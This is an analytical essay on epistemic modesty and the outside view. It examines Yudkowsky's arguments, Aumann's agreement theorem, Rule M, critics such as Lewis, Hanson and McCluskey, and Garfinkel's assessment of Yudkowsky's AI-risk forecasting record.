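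Yudkowsky asks readers to treat his retelling as "unfair and biased". One reader replied that Yudkowsky could have spent an hour with each person checking what they had meant. Yudkowsky also doesn't say whether the Snowshoes company outgrew the average Flippers company, so the story can't show that the outside view misled the Snowshoes founder.

### When each view works

Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works better than the inside view when cases have similar causes, people tend to be too optimistic, and unforeseen trouble is common, as with Christmas shopping. It fails in new situations where the causes differ, because there may be no similar cases, or no way to tell which ones matter. Then, he says, you need a model of the causes, even a rough one. He notes that engineers used models to plot the first moon rocket's path before launch, and that they can use them to verify computer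 chips before manufacture.

These examples make the inside view look too good, because the physics behind a rocket's path had passed centuries of tests, while a founder's theory of their customers has usually passed none. The rule also works better when applied to individual questions than to whole projects. Buehler and colleagues mention the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European countries developed together. It was due to enter service in 1997, but by the time they wrote, the expected date was 2002 and the expected cost had risen from 20 billion to 45 billion. Engineers with a good model can judge whether a new aircraft will fly, but the record of other large projects is very informative about when it will be ready and what it will cost, however new the aircraft is.

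People can also disagree about which cases count as similar. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own comparison is the true outside view. He gives a numerical example in the book's online supplement, *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary conversation set in 2010, just after he has started *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction meant to convey what it is like to think rationally. A critic called Pat Modesto considers how likely the story is to become the most-reviewed Harry Potter story on the site fanfiction.net.

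The site has about 500,000 such stories, so one picked at random has a 1 in 500,000 chance. Pat accepts that Yudkowsky writes better than most. He discards the 99% of stories he considers bad or uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious rivals, and places Yudkowsky in the top tenth of those. That makes the chance 1 in 500. He then lowers it to 1 in 1,000 because of the better stories on other sites. All these comparisons are reasonable, but the highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest.

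Yudkowsky's character estimates the chance of success at about 10% by imagining bets. He would gladly bet on success at 20 to 1 and would start to feel nervous about betting against it at 4 to 1. The geometric mean of 20 and 4 is about 9, and odds of 9 to 1 against mean a 10% chance.

Pat then tries breaking the project into steps. He gives an 80% chance that Yudkowsky stays enthusiastic, 50% that he writes fast enough, 25% that he produces the story he has in mind and 50% that he learns quickly enough. The product is 5%, before allowing for how readers react. Yudkowsky rejects this method because the steps aren't independent, a project can survive a setback in one of them, and adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. These are good objections, but 5% is still half of Yudkowsky's own estimate and fifty times Pat's earlier one.

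By 2014 the story had become the most-reviewed of its kind on the site, and Yudkowsky already knew this when he wrote most of the dialogue that year. He invented Pat, chose a project that had succeeded, and doesn't claim to have written down the 10% estimate in 2010. So the story's success is little evidence that his way of estimating works.

The dialogue does show a question that reference classes leave unsettled. Pat's estimate implies that about a thousand other stories would be as good, and Yudkowsky thinks far fewer existed. Settling this requires reading the leading stories, which Yudkowsky's character says he has done.

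### How far to go against the outside view

McCluskey argues in his *Book Review* that Yudkowsky goes "a bit overboard". Yudkowsky says the outside view fails in new situations, but Tetlock says nothing is completely unique. He says superforecasters, the best performers in his forecasting tournaments, search creatively for comparisons even when an event seems unique. Tetlock also advises balancing the inside and outside views, which McCluskey thinks Yudkowsky treats as rivals. McCluskey is "pretty sure" that Tetlock knows more about the subject than Yudkowsky does.

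McCluskey's argument is more convincing here. Pat's calculation follows Tetlock's advice in outline, since it starts from a base rate and adjusts for what is known about the case. If it went wrong, the error was in the adjustments. The more the answers from reasonable reference classes differ, the more depends on the details of the case, and the better your evidence about those details needs to be. That is a reason to keep considering the reference classes while you build a model.

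Yudkowsky's own method also needs a base rate. In a comment on the book's conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a reader objected that Yudkowsky explains why society might neglect a good idea, but not how often a neglected idea that looks good is actually good. Suppose 2% of the ideas that look good to you are actually good, and society takes up half of the good ones and none of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 such ideas, 10 good ones and 980 bad ones remain untried, so an untried idea has about a 1% chance of being good. Even if society neglected every good idea, the chance would only be 2%.

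If only 1% of your good-looking ideas were good, and each cost as much to try as Yudkowsky's $600 of light bulbs, you would spend about $60,000 per success. If half were good, you would spend $1,200. Yudkowsky also reports a failure, a recipe for a meal-replacement drink, but two cases are too few to show which rate is closer to his. He advises people to "bet on everything" where they will find out the answer. Over time, this would give each person a base rate for their own ideas.

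### The psychology of modesty

Yudkowsky waits until late in the book, after his arguments against modesty, to explain why it is popular, because finding an embarrassing motive for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. He says he disliked asking whether his friend John had deferred to the Bank of Japan because of its status.

Yudkowsky blames two emotions for the overuse of the outside view. One is anxious underconfidence, a fear of failure out of proportion to its consequences. He describes a job-seeker who had programmed in every previous job but thought he needed three months of study before interviewing at a company like Google. Yudkowsky told him to try one interview and see. Someone with this fear may like the outside view because it gives them an excuse to attempt only what people like them usually achieve.

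Status regulation is the urge to put down anyone who claims more standing than they have. Yudkowsky thinks most people feel that you need a certain standing before you may even try for something much higher. In *Hero Licensing*, he describes demanding proof of this standing as asking to see someone's "hero license". Two characters, Pat and Maude, are each most sceptical of his ambitions in the field whose status hierarchy they feel most strongly. Pat, who knows the fan fiction world and its prizes, thinks Yudkowsky has more chance of contributing to AI safety than of writing the most popular story. Maude, who knows little about fan fiction but thinks AI safety is extremely important, finds his AI safety ambitions more outrageous.

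Pat and Maude are fictional, so they illustrate the theory but aren't evidence for it. Yudkowsky's evidence is his own experience. He says that about 90% of the advice on confidence he has recently given in person has been to be less underconfident. He also observes that people who aim above their reference class are called overconfident, while people who fall short of their own record rarely hear that they are underconfident. He argues that if modesty were only about accuracy, its advocates would correct both errors.

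People who come to Yudkowsky for advice aren't a random sample, though, and underconfidence is harder to see because it mostly results in people not trying things. He also says he doesn't feel the status-regulation emotion himself, so he is describing it from the outside. McCluskey recognises anxious underconfidence in himself and finds status regulation plausible but harder to detect. He suggests other causes too, such as people getting less blame for doing nothing or choosing the default.

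A reader who defends modesty thought overconfidence was much more common. If half of a group is 90% sure of something and the other half is 90% sure of the opposite, only half of them can be right. He added that his own incentives all favoured sounding confident, as they do for startup founders and job applicants. Someone defending Yudkowsky replied that internet commenters may be overconfident while the people Yudkowsky meets are not. A count of one man's conversations can't settle this factual question.

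### What forecasting tournaments show

Tetlock's tournaments are a better test of whether people can know that they judge better than others. Superforecasters keep outperforming professional analysts, and even small prediction markets. Yudkowsky says their most important trait is believing that it's possible to do better and working at it. But a modest person can also have the slightly different trait described in the sentence he quotes from Tetlock's *Superforecasting*. There, the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster is commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, which is about three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence.

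Yudkowsky didn't take part in Tetlock's study. In *Hero Licensing*, he mentions a test in which he gave ten ranges, each of which he was 90% sure contained the true value, and nine did. A well-calibrated person would get exactly nine right 39% of the time, and someone whose ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would do so 12% of the time. His result therefore favours good calibration over that level of overconfidence by about three to one, which is encouraging but not strong evidence.

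In the comments on the book's next chapter, the reader who defends modesty suggested that Yudkowsky enter a forecasting tournament. He said that careful averages of many forecasts beat almost every individual, and that the few who beat the average are mostly lucky and can't repeat it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that if Yudkowsky is right, superforecasters should exist and be able to know that they are superforecasters, and that both are less likely on the modest view. The reader replied that no version of modesty treats everyone as equally reliable. Tetlock had told him that other people's forecasts were 10 to 30 times less useful than superforecasters'. He argued that a superforecaster can therefore largely ignore the general public and still defer to an average of other superforecasters.

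They also argued about "extremising", which means moving an averaged forecast further from 50%. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 70% on independent evidence, their average is 70%, but their combined evidence supports odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Extremising improves the forecasts of ordinary groups and worsens those of superforecasters. The critic thought this was because superforecasters had already taken account of each other's evidence, which would be a form of modesty. His opponent said they might instead have reached more extreme forecasts by ignoring weaker forecasters, which would also explain the result.

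On most tournament questions, the critic is right that even a good forecaster should usually adopt a good average as their own belief if one is available. But the average is only good because people work out their own answers before they see it. The critic himself compared such people to active traders, who make the market more efficient but lose money as a group.

Tournament organizers also choose questions that will have a clear answer fairly soon, and many people forecast each one. Nobody was running a tournament on how many snowshoe users would switch to a new model, so the founder had no average forecast to adopt. He had to combine his own model of the customers with the records of companies that only partly resembled his.

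## The argument against deference, from the 2006 essay to Rule M

The snowshoe founder had no average forecast to adopt, but the person in front of him disagreed with him. Defenders of modesty often say that a disagreement like this is itself a reason to change your mind. They appeal to a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976.

### What Aumann proved

The theorem is about ideal Bayesians, who hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them correctly when they learn something. It requires two of them to have the same prior, meaning they would give the same probabilities given the same information. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Under these conditions, their estimates must be equal.

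To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann puts the chance of rain at $p$ and Bob puts it at $q$. Let $C$ be everything that is common knowledge between them. Ann may have made any of several private observations consistent with $C$, but each of them must lead her to $p$, or her estimate wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over those observations gives $p$ as the probability of rain given $C$ alone. The same reasoning applied to Bob gives $q$. Since they share a prior, these are the same probability, so $p = q$.

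Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* showed that two such people can come close to agreement after a conversation of reasonable length. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued that similar results hold under weaker assumptions, because another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows. If two people with the same prior get stuck in a disagreement, at least one of them has made a mistake.

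*Epistemic modesty* (2017) applies this to a disagreement with someone exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you, who gives a 20% chance to something you consider 80% likely. At least one of you is missing something. A modest person adds that you have no reason to think it's the other person rather than you, so you should both move towards the middle.

### The 2006 essay

Yudkowsky attacked that last step in his December 2006 essay "The Modesty Argument". Ideal Bayesians agree, he said, because each is trying to be accurate, not because they are trying to agree. Five accurate maps of a city will match, but someone could also sit at home with the curtains drawn and make five matching maps that are all wrong. People who copy the agreement without the reasoning behind it may get no closer to the truth.

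He conceded that averaging helps a pair of people taken together. One way to grade a probability is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability someone gave to what turned out to be true. Scores closer to zero are better. Suppose a claim is true, and one person gave it 0.9 and another gave it 0.1:

| | Accurate person | Mistaken person | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their estimates | −0.105 | −2.303 | −1.204 |
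| Both move to 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Yudkowsky imagined a creationist offering to settle on a 50% chance that natural selection is true. This compromise would improve their average accuracy but make the more accurate person much less accurate. He said he should accept if he cared about the creationist's accuracy as much as his own, but the offer gives him no evidence against natural selection.

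A modest person can reply that you don't know which of the two people you are. If you are equally likely to be either, moving to 0.5 improves your expected score. But if you are more than about 73% likely to be on the right side, you do better to keep your 0.9 than to move to 0.5. Your expected score is highest when your estimate equals that likelihood.

Hal Finney, who generally favoured following the majority, pointed out in the comments that ideal reasoners don't always move towards each other. In his example, two people each see one of two flipped coins and estimate the chance that both landed heads. The first coin lands heads 60% of the time and the second is fair. Both have landed heads, so the person who sees the first coin says 50% and the person who sees the second says 60%. Either would have said zero after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's estimates, they both go to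 100%. The first person has moved past the second's estimate, and the second has moved away from the first's. Yudkowsky answered that the Modesty Argument is about people who still disagree after hearing each other out, and these two no longer disagree. The example still shows that people can reach agreement without averaging their estimates.

A dispute over a phone bill prompted the essay. A Verizon customer called George tried and failed to convince five levels of customer support that 0.002 dollars per kilobyte differs from 0.002 cents per kilobyte. Averaging would have improved the group's mean score here too, but Yudkowsky couldn't believe that George should have doubted his arithmetic. He admitted that this was an argument from personal incredulity.

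He also compared modesty to doubting that you are awake. People who are awake know that they are, even though dreamers often don't know they are dreaming. Similarly, when someone builds the first superintelligent machine, almost everyone who has ever believed themselves superintelligent will have been wrong, most of them psychiatric patients who thought they were God. It would still be absurd for the machine to conclude that it was probably a patient.

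Yudkowsky couldn't say exactly what made these cases different from an ordinary dispute. He suspected that the answer involved anthropic reasoning, reasoning about which of many possible observers you are, but said that the subject still confused him. He ended by admitting that he couldn't fully explain how to resolve the argument. In practice he used his own judgement about when to be modest.

### Rule M

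By 2017, Yudkowsky was arguing against a specific rule, Rule M. It applies to a broad class of beliefs $X$, such as "I have a better than average way of forming beliefs". This class includes $X_1$, faith in the Bible as the best way, and $X_3$, trust in Bayes's rule. People in $X$ have an average fallibility $F$, and most of them think they are less fallible than the rest. Under Rule M, you estimate your own fallibility as $F$, using only the fact that you belong to $X$. You can't consider how fallible people in $X_3$ are, even if you know that you are one of them.

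Rule M breaks a basic requirement of probability theory, that you use all your evidence. It also has absurd results. If people are awake for 67% of the time that they believe they are awake, Rule M gives you a 33% chance of being asleep now. That figure seems to count all eight hours of a night's sleep as dreaming. With two hours of dreams, the chance would be 2 in 18, or 11%, which is also hard to believe. Rule M also requires the superintelligent machine to conclude that it is a psychiatric patient.

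Yudkowsky's other reductio came from a conversation with a man who suggested thinking of our brains as receivers handed out at random, so that nobody can start by assuming that theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, the man didn't believe in God, as most people with receivers do. "Just no," the man replied. Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't the same way say "just no" to the interpretations of quantum mechanics that he, Yudkowsky, rejects. Deferring only to members of the National Academy of Sciences, who mostly don't believe in God, doesn't solve the problem, because a believer could equally choose to defer only to priests.

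Modest people often ask what would stop a crackpot from defending himself in the same way. Yudkowsky answers that nothing would. He cites Flon's Law, a programmers' saying that there will never be a programming language in which it is difficult to write bad code. He thinks that rules designed to restrain crackpots make everyone else reason worse, and that crackpots will ignore them anyway.

Yudkowsky says in the book that he meant his old line about dreamers as a reductio of Rule M in particular, and that it took him some years to write the rule down. The 2006 essay mostly supports this, since it contains the dreamers, the superintelligence, and an early form of the rule. He once thought that if people who feel 99% certain are right 70% of the time, he should treat his own 99% as 70%, until the superintelligence example changed his mind.

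But in 2006 he was still looking for a "sharp distinction" that would put sane and deluded people in different reference classes. By 2017 he thought he didn't need one, because you can use ordinary evidence to learn that you are awake, whether or not a dreamer could do the same. "Reductio" is a slightly generous word for his 2006 argument, because he found the conclusion absurd but couldn't say which step was wrong.

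### When Yudkowsky defers

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back). He wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local meetups. She wanted to find volunteers, improvise a lesson and see what happened. He expected an improvised lesson to fail and thought he would learn little from the failure. The script took two months and was a "miserable failure" when an experienced leader tried it.

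He concluded that you should never carefully craft something you could improvise and test immediately, even if you expect the test to fail. This is close to the web startup founder's view of early products, a view Yudkowsky argues against elsewhere in the book.

He also became reluctant to disagree with Salamon once they had heard each other's reasons. She had understood his arguments and still disagreed, and he had wrongly judged that he was the one thinking more clearly. So he no longer believed he was better than her at making that judgement, and he thought the conditions for Cowen and Hanson's result did hold between them. He didn't infer that she was right more often about particular questions.

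Yudkowsky treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. He had been sure that Bostrom should leave academia, until Bostrom founded a successful research institute there. Yudkowsky still doubts that it's useful to study "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, but he occasionally reconsiders because Bostrom thinks it may matter.

Yudkowsky argues that modesty wouldn't have helped him with the script, since an outsider comparing reputations would have backed him over Salamon. That's true if modesty means deferring to status. But a modest person who regarded Salamon as an equal would have given her view as much weight as his own from the start, and might have saved most of the two months.

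### Hanson's question

Hanson replied to the 2006 essay that you can criticise a belief without having a formula for the right one. If someone gives a claim a 30% chance and its opposite a 90% chance, you know something is wrong even if you can't say what the numbers should be. He granted that one side may sometimes be obviously right, but asked how you can tell when you are on that side. He said the impression of being obviously right is very unreliable, and that we should trust it less often than we are inclined to until we have reason to think it misleads us less than it misleads others. He also suspected that Verizon is usually right in its disputes with customers, and that George's case was a selected exception.

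Another commenter suggested evidence George could have cited. He might have had high scores in mathematics tests. The support staff were all relying on the same computer display, so their opinions weren't independent. And conceding the point could have obliged Verizon to cut many bills by 99%. An outsider can check facts like these without depending on how certain George feels, so they partly answer Hanson.

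### Lewis's two kinds of belief

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for the stronger position that your conviction should count no more than that of one equally reliable person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges. After a long argument, he is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and she is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam then adjusts the 60% to account for his own reasons, he counts them twice, because they already produced his 80%. Lewis mentions Finney's coins and accepts that simple averaging sometimes fails, but he expects a more exact rule to usually give roughly the same results.

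Adam can still say that the chance is 80% "by my lights" and 60% "all things considered". He should usually announce the first number and act on the second. Suppose Beatrice's own impression is 40%, but she adopts 60% and announces that. Charlie, whose own impression is also 40%, then averages all three announced numbers and gets 60%. The three original impressions average only 53%. Charlie's figure is higher because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice.

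This distinction also answers a complaint in the 2006 essay. Yudkowsky had seen two people accept modesty and then carry on with their unpopular theories exactly as before, saying that science benefits when people pursue their own ideas. He suspected this was an excuse. Lewis thinks they can reasonably carry on, provided they admit that they are probably wrong. He quotes Scott Sumner, the economist whose criticism of the Bank of Japan Yudkowsky had adopted. Yudkowsky was more willing to act on Sumner's view than Sumner himself, who says that his job is to argue for his own model, but that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy.

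Lewis objects that inadequacy analysis has to show that you would do better than the experts, not just that they are biased. Drug companies want evidence that favours their products, but this is easier to get if the drug works, so even a badly biased field is usually better than guessing. In the discussion of his essay, he said that Yudkowsky needs to claim both that in a fairly large number of cases experts fail badly enough for a reasonable outsider to beat them, and that outsiders can reliably pick out those cases.

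Lewis gives God's existence a 10% chance rather than saying "just no". He mostly discounts the world's majority because people don't form religious beliefs independently, and he mostly discounts philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. Intelligent and well-informed people tend towards atheism, but enough excellent thinkers are religious to keep him from going much lower than 10%. He admits that choosing and weighing experts like this starts to resemble the inside view.

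Lewis has more trouble with modesty itself, because most philosophers who study disagreement reject views as strong as his. He therefore exempts modesty from its own rule. He calls this exemption inelegant, and it is also hard to distinguish from "just no".

### A weaker rule

A less extreme form of modesty avoids Yudkowsky's reductios. You could start from the average of your class and then update on tested signs of reliability. A 67% chance that you are awake is odds of 2 to 1. Suppose a page of print stays the same when you look away and back in 90% of waking moments and 1% of dreaming ones. If the page stays the same once, the odds rise to 180 to 1, and the chance that you are asleep falls to about half a percent. The superintelligent machine can set itself apart from the patients by solving problems that none of them can. The billions who believe in God count for less if many of them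 got the belief from the same few sources.

Abram Demski reaches a similar position in *Timeless Modesty?* (2017). He imagines putting a chip in everyone's brain that can adjust their beliefs but can't remove their biases. A chip that averages people's opinions whenever they disagree would be better than nothing, but it would be much better to first estimate how reliable each person is and have people with poor judgement copy those with good judgement.

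Cowen and Hanson had already recommended something like this. A commenter on the 2006 essay quoted their advice to look for observable signs of self-deception and to disagree only with people who show more of them than you do. So criticizing Rule M is a fair reply to the man who thought of brains as random receivers, but not to Hanson.

The weaker rule is also close to Yudkowsky's own advice, which is to judge your own brain's failures as evenhandedly as you judge other people's. But he doesn't always restrict himself to tested signs. He says he has studied the research on bias and practised calibration, and that in his experience this helped. A creationist can also say that his methods have helped him. Hanson's question therefore has to be answered by looking at results, and Yudkowsky accepts this kind of test for his opponents. He says he would take modesty very seriously if it had a sensible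 formal basis and its advocates outperformed him and others.

### Yudkowsky's track record

The book reports several of Yudkowsky's mistakes, including the script, his advice to Bostrom and the meal-replacement drink. Lewis, in the same discussion, thought the book's two main successes, Japan and the light bulbs, were weak evidence, and Barnett's correction later weakened the Japan example. Lewis also compares people with a reputation for being right against the consensus to venture capitalists, who succeed more often than chance even though most of their bets fail.

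Carl Shulman, who had pressed Lewis to say what modesty implied about God, was more positive. He thought Yudkowsky had some striking successes but tended to overestimate how often institutions are dysfunctional. Shulman said Yudkowsky had researched quantum mechanics properly, but not nutrition or the common law. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky had written of his own "amazing bet-losing capability", while the economist Bryan Caplan, who almost always bets on the consensus, had won every bet.

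Ben Garfinkel made the most detailed case against Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people were believing this on Yudkowsky's authority. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him, but cited earlier predictions as reasons not to. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough that would transform the economy. AI has instead advanced by using enormous computing power and data. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky deserves no more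 deference on AI risk than anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked", and some readers thought them unfair. One compared citing the earliest to digging up an old school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky disowns on his website everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age start an organisation because they expect a technology to kill everyone within about a decade, and that the prediction closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one.

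Another critic said that Yudkowsky had identified the important questions about AI before almost anyone else, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for such work. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but suggested correcting for it, perhaps by halving his stated probabilities, and still giving his views a lot of weight. He thought an error of that size would rarely change a funding decision.

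Someone else replied that it can matter enormously. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%.

Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to defend his conclusion about how much to defer, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He still thought the examples suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also denied that the first person to take an idea seriously is necessarily the best judge of it, since that person may have been early because they were too confident.
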